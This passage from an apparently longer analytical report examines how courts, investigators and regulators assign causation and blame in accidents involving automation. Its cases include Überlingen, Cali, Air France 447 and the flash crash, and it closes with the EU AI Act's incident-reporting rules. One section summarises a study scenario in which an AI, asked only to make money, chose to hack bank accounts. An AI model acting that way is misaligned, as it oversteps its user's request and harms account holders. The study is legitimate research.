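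News coverage of the final report in January 2013 differed in emphasis. *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*, an article on Risk.net, focused on management failures and a misguided plan to reduce the office's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. GlobalCapital's headline, *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*, focused on the model. That headline is misleading because VaR estimates possible future losses, not losses that have already happened. The Senate subcommittee found that the office had hidden actual losses by misstating the value of its positions.

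A company investigating itself also has an interest in where responsibility falls. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, criticised the bank's report for adopting chief executive Jamie Dimon's view of his role. But in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), the board stated that Dimon bore "ultimate responsibility" for the failures, and it cut his pay for the year from $23 million to $11.5 million. The filing also acknowledged that regulators might reach different conclusions. The Senate subcommittee was harsher, accusing the office of manipulating models and avoiding oversight.

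Banking rules can penalise a bank for an inaccurate VaR without any inquiry into who relied on it. Supervisors count the days on which a bank's trading loss exceeds its VaR, and a bank with too many such days may have to hold more capital. After market turmoil followed new US tariffs in spring 2025, JPMorgan had to hold billions of dollars more, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty*. The extra capital did not imply that the model had misled a trader.

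### The disputed cause of the flash crash

The Dow Jones index was down nearly 990 points, or about 9 per cent, at the lowest point of the flash crash on 6 May 2010. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) released their final findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

The staff focused on one large sale of E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* identifies the seller as the fund company Waddell & Reed. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that Waddell & Reed's trader could have arranged a single large trade, handed the order to an intermediary or managed it personally. Instead, the trader chose an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

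The trader set the algorithm to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The approximate duration of the sale was therefore:

minutes needed = 75,000 / (0.09 × contracts traded per minute)

At an average market volume of 2,800 contracts a minute, the sale would take about five hours, which Posner says is usual for a sale of this size. At 42,000 a minute, it would take 20 minutes, about as long as it actually took. The trader chose the rule, but the speed depended on market volume. If other traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, volume rose and the algorithm sold faster, even without new long-term buyers.

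CNNMoney (2010) reported that the sale had "sparked" the crash, but also said the market was already under stress over European debt. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded from the same findings that there was "no one culprit". Chilton pointed out that sellers were already struggling to find buyers before the large sale, and that the disruption then spread to other markets. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, disagreed that the cause was systemic and blamed a badly timed trade that "could have happened to anyone".

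CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, objected to the emphasis on the sale. It argued that the order was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's trading in the contract. It also pointed out that the algorithm sold more than half of the contracts while prices were recovering. The small share of daily volume is weak evidence, because a modest sale can have a large effect when there are few buyers. The timing is a better argument, since contracts sold during the recovery cannot have caused the earlier fall, but it leaves open whether the crash would have happened without the earlier sales. CME also had an interest in defending its market and one of its users.

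In 2015 the US authorities brought cases against Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' home in west London, accusing him of spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders intending to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. Sarao had used an automated program to place large sell orders that made it look as if more people wanted to sell. The CFTC alleged that these orders contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers on the day of the crash.

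The 2010 findings did not mention Sarao. His orders and the Waddell & Reed sale could both have contributed to the crash, because a fragile market might have withstood either one alone. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. The spoofing offence depended on his intention to cancel his orders, so the court could convict him without deciding whether the orders had helped cause the crash.

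## How courts divided fault after the same accidents

Courts that award damages for a death, or convict someone of causing one, have to decide what caused it. But they rule only on the people and companies before them, under laws that differ between countries. After the 2002 collision over Überlingen, judges in Switzerland, Germany and Spain considered much the same events and held different parties responsible.

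### The Swiss and German rulings on Überlingen

Swiss prosecutors charged eight employees of Skyguide, the company that controlled the airspace. The controller on duty could not stand trial because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision had stabbed the controller to death in 2004. According to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007), the district court in Bülach convicted four of the eight of manslaughter in September 2007. Three managers received one-year suspended sentences for leaving a single controller in charge, and the employee responsible for that night's maintenance work received a lighter sentence. The Independent reported that the court acquitted the other four, including a controller who had been on a break at the time.

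The defendants argued that they had no reason to think the practice was dangerous, and largely blamed the dead controller. Judge Rainer Hohler responded with a but-for test, saying, "A simple ban on coffee breaks would have been enough," according to a Reuters report carried by Oneindia (2007). He also rejected the excuse that somebody else could have prevented the disaster, according to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*.

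The BFU had listed the staffing as a systemic cause and the controller's late instruction as an immediate one. The court did not need to rank the two causes, because the managers were on trial for the staffing. Its finding depends on whether a second controller would have noticed the conflict in time, or left the first one free to notice it. That seems likely, since the first controller was working at two screens.

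A German court had ruled on the collision a year earlier, after Bashkirian Airlines, which operated the Tupolev, sued the German state for €2.6 million. DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) reports that the court in Konstanz held the state liable because it had let Skyguide control part of German airspace without validly transferring that task to Switzerland. The presiding judge thought that the warning program and telephone, which were down for maintenance that night, could have prevented the crash.

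The invalid transfer was not a but-for cause of the collision, because the same controller would have sat at the same two screens if Germany had handed over the task properly. The flaw determined only who was liable for Skyguide's mistakes.

### The two Barcelona judgments

Relatives of 30 people who died on the Tupolev sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American makers of the TCAS equipment on both aircraft. A federal judge in New Jersey sent the case to Spain, where the courts applied New Jersey law to Honeywell and Arizona law to ACSS. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015), the final ruling by Spain's Supreme Court, sets out the three defects that the families alleged:

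- **Manufacture:** the equipment should have reversed the Boeing's command to descend, under its own specification, but did not.
- **Design:** the software was too slow to reverse commands, and a better version existed.
- **Information:** the pilot's guide did not make clear that TCAS commands took priority over a controller's instructions.

In 2010 the first judge accepted only the complaint about the guide. To show that the equipment should have reversed its command, the families had to prove that the aircraft had been more than 100 feet apart vertically. The judge thought this possible or even probable, but not proved. If "probable" meant more likely than not, the families' evidence would have met the standard of proof in both American states.

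The judge assigned 60 per cent of the responsibility to the control centre and 40 per cent to the Tupolev pilot's error. Because the unclear guide had contributed to that error, the judge then split the 40 per cent equally between the pilot and the manufacturers:

0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

Arizona law allowed ACSS to pay only this 20 per cent. New Jersey law did not allow Honeywell to share responsibility with parties the families had not sued in the case. The judge therefore ordered Honeywell to pay $125,813 and ACSS to pay $25,163 for one family's financial losses, although both were liable for the same guide. *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012), a presentation by two Eurocontrol staff, puts the total award at about $10.5 million.

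In 2012 the appeal court found all three defects and held the manufacturers solely responsible. It reasoned that TCAS was the last barrier against a collision, and that a reversed command would have prevented this one regardless of what the controller and crew had done earlier. It raised the total to $66.5 million.

The two courts disagreed about a fact as well as about the law. The appeal court concluded that the aircraft had been far enough apart for a reversal, but that the equipment had processed altitude data too slowly to give one. As evidence, it pointed to altitudes that stayed the same in the recordings for four seconds at a time. The manufacturers replied that the equipment recorded altitude only in steps of 128 feet. On that account, an aircraft could show the same figure for four seconds at any rate of descent up to:

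128 feet / 4 seconds = 32 feet per second, or 1,920 feet per minute

Repeated figures would therefore be suspicious only during a faster descent. The appeal court knew about the steps and still found a delay.

### What Spain's Supreme Court changed

In January 2015 the Supreme Court partly reversed the appeal ruling. It rejected the finding of a design defect, because the manufacturers could sell only software approved by the US aviation regulator, which did not approve the improved version until 2009. It upheld the findings on the other two defects, since it could overturn findings of fact only if they were plainly wrong or arbitrary. It also restored the Zurich control centre as a joint cause.

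The court did not hold the Tupolev's crew responsible. Following the Swiss criminal court, it reasoned that the controller giving the instruction had seemed to have a full view of the traffic. It added that the mistaken report of traffic to the right had suggested there was an aircraft TCAS could not detect, though the report came only after the descent had begun.

| Ruling | Defendants | What the court held responsible | Division of fault |
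|---|---|---|---|
| Konstanz, 2006 | The German state | Skyguide's failures, for which the state had to answer | State liable |
| Bülach, 2007 | Eight Skyguide employees | Leaving one controller in charge, among other failings | Four convicted, four acquitted |
| Barcelona, 2010 | Honeywell and ACSS | The control centre, the pilot and the unclear guide | 60, 20 and 20 per cent |
| Barcelona appeal, 2012 | Honeywell and ACSS | Three defects in TCAS | Manufacturers 100 per cent |
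| Spain's Supreme Court, 2015 | Honeywell and ACSS | Two defects in TCAS and the control centre | 50 per cent each |

The BFU's report listed the crew's decision to keep descending as an immediate cause. For that decision, a court assigned the pilot 20 per cent of the fault in 2010, but courts assigned none in 2012 and 2015.

Honeywell and ACSS complained that the families were contradicting themselves. The families had also sued the airline in Spain and pursued Skyguide in Switzerland, and in the airline case they had submitted an expert report blaming the crew and Skyguide. The Tribunal Supremo saw no bad faith in this. The families could argue in each case that the defendant was fully responsible, and leave the court to decide the defendant's share.

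### When a later act breaks the chain

An intervening cause is an event between a defendant's act and the harm that, in a court's judgement, ends the defendant's responsibility. Lawyers say it breaks the chain of causation, though the earlier act may still pass the but-for test. Suppose a garage repairs a car badly, so the owner takes a taxi, and a drunk driver hits the taxi. Without the bad repair, the owner would not have been in the taxi, but a court would be unlikely to hold the garage responsible for the injury.

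Courts often ask whether the later event was foreseeable and whether the defendant had a duty to guard against it. These questions are especially important for automated advice because a person's decision always comes between the advice and the harm. If every such decision broke the chain of causation, suppliers would never be liable for bad advice.

The TCAS manufacturers argued that the controller and the crew had created the danger over Überlingen, and that their product had at worst failed to help. The Supreme Court rejected this argument. It compared TCAS with airbags and fire-protection systems, which exist to limit harm that someone else may have caused. Version 7.0 could reverse a command because some pilots were known to disobey, so a pilot's disobedience could not excuse a failure to reverse it.

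The appeal court had made the opposite mistake by letting the last failure cancel the earlier ones. The Supreme Court accepted that the last failure can sometimes be serious enough to do that, but here the control centre's failings were too serious to ignore. The centre had too few staff and faulty communications, and the controller did not check whether the instruction had worked.

### One letter at Cali

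On 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board. The pilots had accepted a more direct approach to the airport than they had planned, and were trying to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo.

The pilots' charts identified the Rozo beacon by the letter R. One of the pilots typed R into the flight management computer, which displayed a list of beacons that did not include Rozo, because the database stored it under its full name. The pilot selected the first beacon on the list, Romeo, which was near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away, and the aircraft turned left towards the mountains. When the crew noticed and turned back, high ground lay between them and the airport, and they were still descending.

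The list and the route to Romeo were advice until the pilot confirmed the selection, after which the autopilot followed the route. The Colombian investigators gave four probable causes, all concerning the crew: poor planning of the approach and use of automation, failure to abandon the approach, loss of awareness of height and terrain, and failure to return to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. They listed the mismatch between the names in the computer and those on the charts as a contributing factor.

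American Airlines and its insurers had paid about $300 million to victims and their families, and the airline wanted to share the cost with Jeppesen Sanderson, which supplied the database, and Honeywell, which made the computer. According to FlightGlobal, American accepted that its crew was mainly to blame but accused the companies of knowingly leaving the database defect uncorrected for years. The companies' lawyers answered that the pilots could have called up the right beacon.

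According to CBS News' *Jury*, a federal judge ruled in 1997 that the crew caused the crash and that no reasonable jury could find otherwise. An appeals court rejected that ruling and left the question to a jury. In 2000, after a nine-week trial in Miami, the jury assigned 75 per cent of the fault to American, 17 per cent to Jeppesen and 8 per cent to Honeywell. The suppliers' shares of the whole $300 million would be $51 million and $24 million, but the verdict left the actual amounts to further hearings.

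The verdict is compatible with the Colombian report, since both put most of the emphasis on the crew. But the jury attributed a specific share of the damages to the database, while the investigators only had to say that it had contributed.

### The conviction of Airbus and Air France

The French criminal case over Air France 447 depended on how certain a causal link has to be. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, but another court ordered Airbus and Air France to stand trial two years later. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted them of involuntary manslaughter. It found some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

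Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both Airbus and Air France and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Its summary of the faults, *Les fautes retenues*, lists four by Airbus and two by Air France.

The court first faulted Airbus for not adding a general message to the crew's failure display to explain the origin of the problem. It held that such a message, shown within seconds, would have enabled the crew to react properly, and that Airbus should have introduced one after the first incidents involving all three airspeed probes. It also faulted Airbus for not introducing a stall recovery procedure, for classing probe failures as "major" instead of "hazardous", and for not keeping airlines properly informed. The higher classification would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded. The court faulted Air France for training its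 crews inadequately and making too little use of their reports of earlier incidents.

The court found that each of the company's faults had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to the situation that made the deaths possible. "Indirect" means that the negligence helped create that situation but did not cause the deaths by itself. "Certain" applies only to the company's contribution, so there is still some doubt about what the pilots would have done with better information. They had not called for the existing procedure for unreliable airspeed and might have overlooked a new message too, though better training could have made them more likely to use the procedure or the message.

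The appeal court's reasoning resembles the Australian bureau's link-by-link approach, while the 2023 court seems to have wanted an indisputable link to the accident itself. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, although the appeal court also judged the companies' conduct more harshly.

Airbus argued that the pilots' errors alone caused the accident and broke the causal chain. The court replied that Airbus's own faults ruled this out. That reason is incomplete as stated, because a later error can break the chain even when an earlier fault exists. The stronger reason is that proper information and training are supposed to prevent the kind of mistake the pilots made, so their error could hardly be independent of a failure to provide them.

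None of the listed faults concerns the flight director, although the BEA thought its automatic return had probably played a role. The criminal court had to judge the negligence described in the charges, whereas the BEA could look at anything that might endanger another flight.

Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the 2019 decision to drop the case, the prosecutors' position at the first trial and the 2023 acquittal. Air France pointed out that courts had twice ruled out its criminal liability. Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews only points of law.

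### Why percentages of fault do not measure causal strength

The Cali percentages make it look as if the crew caused three quarters of the crash. But the crash would not have happened without the crew's errors, and it probably would not have happened if typing R had brought up Rozo. If both are true, correcting either would have prevented all 159 deaths. Each accounts for 100 per cent of the harm under the but-for test, and together they add up to:

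100 + 100 = 200 per cent

When a jury's percentages of fault must add up to 100, the jury usually divides them by comparing how far each party fell short of what it should have done. A supplier assigned 8 per cent of the fault may therefore still have made a mistake without which nobody would have died.

The percentages also depend on who is eligible for a share. The first Barcelona judge could count the absent control centre when calculating what ACSS owed, but not when calculating what Honeywell owed. Even the Supreme Court's even split did not lead to an even bill. For a family with a $3 million award and no settlement, the amounts were:

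| | Appeal court, 2012 | Supreme Court, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| ACSS | $1,500,000 | $750,000 |
| **Total from the manufacturers** | **$3,000,000** | **$2,250,000** |

The manufacturers still owed 75 per cent of the award, although the court had assigned their side 50 per cent of the fault. The court chose 50 per cent because TCAS and the control centre both existed to prevent collisions, both failed, and either could have prevented this one. Those reasons would support attributing 100 per cent of the causation to each.

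A percentage of fault also differs from the share of wrong decisions attributable to advice. Even if 75 per cent of wrong decisions are attributable to advice, a jury can give the supplier a small share of the fault, perhaps because the supplier had warned users clearly and they had ignored an obvious error.

The division of fault may determine only a small part of what a defendant owes, as *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about supervised automation, shows. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, reached for a dropped phone while pressing the accelerator. The car ran through a junction and struck a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her companion. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver, who had already settled, and 33 per cent on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about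 $43 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla said it would appeal.

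## Whether the decider gets too much of the blame

The Florida jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla. That split cannot show whether the driver got too much of the blame, because it does not measure how much each party contributed to the crash. A critic who calls the blame excessive needs a standard to compare it with, and the best-known argument of this kind uses how much control the person had.

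### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over the system. The operator then protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash.

Automation divides control among designers, managers, software and operators, but the rules on responsibility have not changed. A US federal regulation still makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft and the final authority over it, even though the autopilot now does most of the flying. Certification also shifts blame toward the pilot, because an autopilot meets its standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then takes over badly, as people often do after hours of monitoring, the autopilot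 has still met its standard and only the pilot can be faulted.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. A presidential commission found systemic problems and called for better control-room design, but it wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", and newspaper headlines blamed human error.

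Three Mile Island fits the argument well because the operators acted on misleading readings. Air France 447, Elish's second case, fits less well. American news reports did concentrate on the pilots and mentioned the known problem with the airspeed probes only further down. But the pilots had more direct control than usual, because the computers had stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall, and Elish accepts that the crew had enough information to recover. Their lack of practice, after years of mostly monitoring automated aircraft, is a good reason to blame them less, but it concerns their preparation more than their control.

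Most of Elish's evidence comes from press coverage. The article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, although Elish suggests these perceptions can influence official reports.

### How an investigation can stop at the decider

Investigators work backwards from the harm and have to stop somewhere. Automated advice contributes to harm through somebody's decision, so an investigator who stops at the first human act will never reach the advice. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a European guide, lists analyses that stop at direct causes as a symptom of failing to learn.

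An investigator's method can have a similar effect. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight used what the paper calls complex linear models, which trace an accident to several causes that combine along a chain. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organisations and information. But the causes investigators find reflect the model they start with, and those causes then become the problems people fix. If a model treats people and technology separately, and the equipment passes its tests, an investigator may attribute the whole failure to people, even if the fault lies in how the two worked together.

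*One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compares the inquiries by the hospital, the health regulator and the national accident investigation authority into a heart patient's death at a Swedish university hospital in October 2010. Staff had moved the patient to another intensive care unit because of a bed shortage, and a nurse found the patient lifeless that night. The heart monitor had failed to sound an alarm because nobody had set it to detect the patient's pacemaker.

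| Investigator | Time taken | Length of report |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 4 months | 14 pages |
| Health regulator | 24 months | 18 pages |
| Accident investigation authority | 33 months | 81 pages |

The hospital and the accident authority each named four causal factors, all from the last few hours of the patient's life. The regulator mainly reviewed the hospital's account and added no factors. The accident authority identified 17 incident reports about heart monitoring in the same unit between 2006 and 2012, and noted that the monitor's manual was 366 pages long, but none of the three inquiries analysed how staff and monitor worked together. All three accepted that the equipment had no fault, and the accident authority relied on the manufacturer's examination for this finding.

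Wrigstad and colleagues conclude that all three attributed the death mainly to staff behaviour. That conclusion is partly a matter of interpretation, because the eight factors included too few nurses and no formal routine for transferring patients. These are failings of the hospital, and a cause can be close to the accident without being the fault of the person at the bedside.

Recorders can also bias the evidence towards blaming people. The hospital staff said they had noticed no alarms from the patient, but the manufacturer's files showed that someone had silenced four red alarms at the control centre, though not why this had seemed reasonable. On Air France 447, the recorder stored the pilots' sidestick movements but not the flight director bars they may have been following.

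The order in which evidence appears also affects who gets blamed. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Within days, television channels were repeating footage of the driver looking down just before the impact, and the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, the NTSB's preliminary report showed that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. The driver was supervising automation, not acting on its advice, but early footage could also draw blame to someone who followed automated advice, because a video of a person is easier to understand than a software log.

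A manual can give the user a duty to check everything. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties that come with a job, from causal responsibility, a person's actual influence on the outcome. A sentence in a manual can increase the user's role responsibility without changing their causal responsibility. It also makes the user's failure easy to prove, because an investigator needs only the rule and evidence that the user did not follow it, while proving a design flaw may take months of testing.

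### Experiments on who observers blame

Psychologists have tested whether people who hear about an accident blame the human more than the machine. Awad and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car and a second was supposed to correct mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale, and in the first three studies they also rated how far each had caused the death. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

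| Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 786 | A short scenario | 16.9 |
| 382 | A short scenario | 17.5 |
| 389 | A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 375 | A realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 2,000, representative of the US population | A realistic news article | 2.6 |

The gap was in the same direction in every study, but its size varied greatly. When the last study repeated the fourth with a national sample, the gap shrank by about three quarters, to 2.6 points. A gap that small could hardly explain a jury's decision to assign one side most of the fault.

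The first study also showed that people can blame a machine less when a human supervises it. For the same mistake, participants gave a machine in the main driving role 68 points when a second machine was supervising it and 57 when a human was.

Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, compared driving with air traffic control, with the AI as a tool, a trainee or a manager. They surveyed 321 people in Britain and then a nationally representative sample of 1,042. In both settings, participants blamed the human less than the AI, except when the AI was a trainee. This suggests that supervising an AI attracts blame, perhaps because people expect a supervisor to answer for a trainee, as the coach did in the Geneva near miss. It also counts against the idea that the human always gets more blame than the AI.

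Having the option to intervene may increase the blame people receive, even if they don't use it. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that observers blamed people more for an AI's mistake if those people could in theory have taken control. People who receive automated advice always have that option. However, Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes an experiment in which people assigned part of the responsibility to an AI assistant, but not to an instrument without AI, even though they saw the assistant purely as a tool.

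### When an AI gives the instruction

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes five studies in which money disappeared from hacked bank accounts. The first had 50 participants and the others about 160 each, all from Britain and the United States. In the first study, a user asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42.

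The result reversed when the user told the AI to hack the accounts. The researchers then swapped the roles, so the AI gave that instruction and a human carried it out. This swapped version is the closest of their scenarios to automated advice. The table shows the average causal ratings for each role.

| Role | When a human had it | When an AI had it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the instruction to hack | 82 | 56 |
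| Carrying it out | 84 | 62 |

The human got more than 20 extra points in either role. Participants also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party, a form of the but-for test, and their answers for the human and the AI did not differ significantly in these scenarios. They therefore rated the human as more of a cause without thinking the human had made more difference to the outcome.

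The comparison with real advice is limited because robbing a bank is plainly wrong, whoever suggests it. A doctor who follows advice to give the wrong dose has no such obvious sign that the advice is wrong. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the human as more autonomous and so freer to refuse.

The number of parties in the story also changed the ratings. When the researchers added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants gave the user a lower causal rating but hardly changed the AI's. Another version described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, and the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25 in the scenario where the user had asked only for money. An accident report that describes "the system" in one sentence may therefore make the decider look like a larger cause than a report that describes each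 component.

### Mock jurors and radiologists

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 US adults a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions, an AI had also examined the scan. When the AI had found the abnormality, 72.9 per cent of participants judged against the radiologist. Participants were less likely to do so when the AI had also missed it, according to Penn State. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein saying that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI.

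This differs from a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a machine's failure. The jurors were harshest on the radiologist when the AI was right. When both were wrong, they seem to have partly excused the radiologist because the AI was wrong too.

The harsher judgement may still be unfair, because a correct warning looks more convincing after the diagnosis is known. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only five show a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right, but a lawsuit will concern one of the five. Jurors became more lenient when they were told the AI's error rates.

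The same team later tested whether a radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75 per cent found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had reviewed it twice, although the mistake and the injury were the same. Jurors seem to give credit for visible checking even when it does not help the patient.

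### The case for holding deciders responsible

Pilots, doctors and traders accept the authority to reject advice, and their employers pay them partly for their judgement. Passengers and patients rely on that judgement. These professionals often have information the machine lacks, as the Royal Majesty's second officer did when lookouts reported white water ahead. Their decisions also usually pass the but-for test. If people did make the mistakes, a long list of findings against them is not evidence of bias. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because a machine cannot answer to society in the same way.

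Excusing deciders could also make accidents more likely. Awad and colleagues warn that drivers may learn not to correct a machine's mistake if that shifts the blame away from them. They mention a similar suspicion that judges rely on computerised risk scores partly to reduce their own responsibility if a released defendant commits a crime.

A simple calculation shows why this matters more as advice improves. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always finds an error. For a decider who cares only about personal cost, checking is worthwhile if:

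chance that the advice is wrong × personal cost of missing the error > cost of checking

If checking the advice takes five minutes and the advice is wrong once in 100 times, a purely self-interested decider has reason to check only if the personal consequences of an error would be worse than losing 500 minutes. If the advice is wrong once in 10,000 times, that threshold rises to 50,000 minutes, or about 830 hours. Most professionals also care about the people they might harm, but their selfish reason to check weakens as the advice becomes more reliable.

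By the same calculation, designers bear some of the responsibility. Cutting the check from five minutes to 30 seconds has the same effect on the decision as making the penalty ten times heavier, without punishing anyone. Blame can also discourage independent judgement. If jurors are harsher on radiologists who disagree with an AI that turns out to be right, radiologists who fear a lawsuit have a reason to agree with it. The argument for accountability is therefore strongest when a person had a practical way to check and did not use it.

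### Findings against designers and organisations

Many findings do not fit the claim that the nearest human takes the blame. Spain's Supreme Court assigned the crew none of the fault for the Überlingen collision, the Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France, and British regulators fined Citigroup without naming its trader. The rail investigators that Young describes did not aim their recommendations at the lookout.

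Other findings better fit the view that the decider gets too much of the blame. For example, two physicists in Panama were sentenced to prison, the NTSB chose late reverse thrust as the probable cause at Midway, and all four probable causes of the Cali crash concerned the crew.

Elish offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six known massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The New York Times blamed a computer mistake in its headline. Elish suggests that the operators escaped blame because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and because the operators could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. The second reason does not explain why the physicists in Panama were blamed, since the screen looked normal there too. The difference may be that the physicists could have found the error by calculating the dose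 by hand.

The type of proceeding seems to explain much of the variation. Financial rules mostly bind firms, so regulators fine firms. The families in Barcelona had sued the manufacturers, so the court had to decide what the manufacturers owed. The pilots of flight 447 had died, so they could not stand trial. None of these outcomes shows whether investigators in general give too much weight to the decider.

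### What a fair count would need

To find out whether the decider gets too much of the blame, researchers would have to choose the accidents before reading the findings. Famous cases are a poor sample because they may be famous for an obvious human culprit or a scandal about the machine. Researchers would also need to separate no-blame investigations from trials and enforcement cases, and main causes from contributing factors and recommendations.

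The next step, a count of findings about automated advice, could follow the model of Wrigstad and colleagues. They classified each cause by how long before the death it occurred and by whether it lay inside the department, elsewhere in the hospital or outside the hospital. The count would also need to record whether each cause concerned the decider, the machine's output, the machine's design or the organisation that introduced the machine.

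Counting the findings would still not show how much blame the decider deserved. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, 2019) offers one possible benchmark. It uses a mathematical model to calculate a worker's causal responsibility for a common fault in a dairy factory. The automation judged the fault so much better than the worker did that the best strategy was always to follow it. The worker therefore added nothing, and the calculated responsibility was zero. Outside observers, such as managers, assigned the worker much more responsibility.

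That benchmark works for a job as a whole but not for every accident in it, because it describes an ideal worker who always follows the automation. Under the but-for test, a real worker who ignored a correct indication could still have caused the damage.

For a fair count, the researchers would also need the logs and interviews behind the published reports, and reviewers who had not seen the official conclusion. If investigators never examined the software, a count based on their findings would repeat the omission. Young similarly points out that researchers who apply a new method to an old report can work only with the evidence that the original investigators collected.

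A study of whether investigators blame the decider too much would need to include cases in which people prevented harm, as well as accidents. Suppose a dosing program makes 1,000 errors and doctors catch 990 of them. The other ten patients get the wrong dose. Someone who read only those ten reports would find that a doctor had missed the error every time, although doctors had caught 99 per cent of the program's errors.

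## What AI incident reporting rules count as a cause

Researchers can count only recorded incidents, and new rules on AI incidents make companies judge causation before they report. The most detailed rules are in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires the company that supplied a system to decide within days whether the system caused the harm, often before anyone independent has seen the evidence.

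### Who has to report, and when

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems in certain regulated products. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

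Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the online text of the reporting rule, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Some reports go to the Commission's own AI Office instead. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. If somebody has died, suspecting a link is enough. The final deadline runs from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

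- 15 days in most cases;
- 10 days for a death;
- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or for an infringement that affects people across several EU countries.

A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. After an air accident, by contrast, an independent board leads the inquiry and the manufacturer only supplies experts.

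Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Without this rule, a company could update a faulty program and leave nobody able to test the version that gave the advice. But the provider does not need the authorities' permission, and the article does not expressly require it to keep a copy of the old version.

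### The but-for test in the Commission's draft

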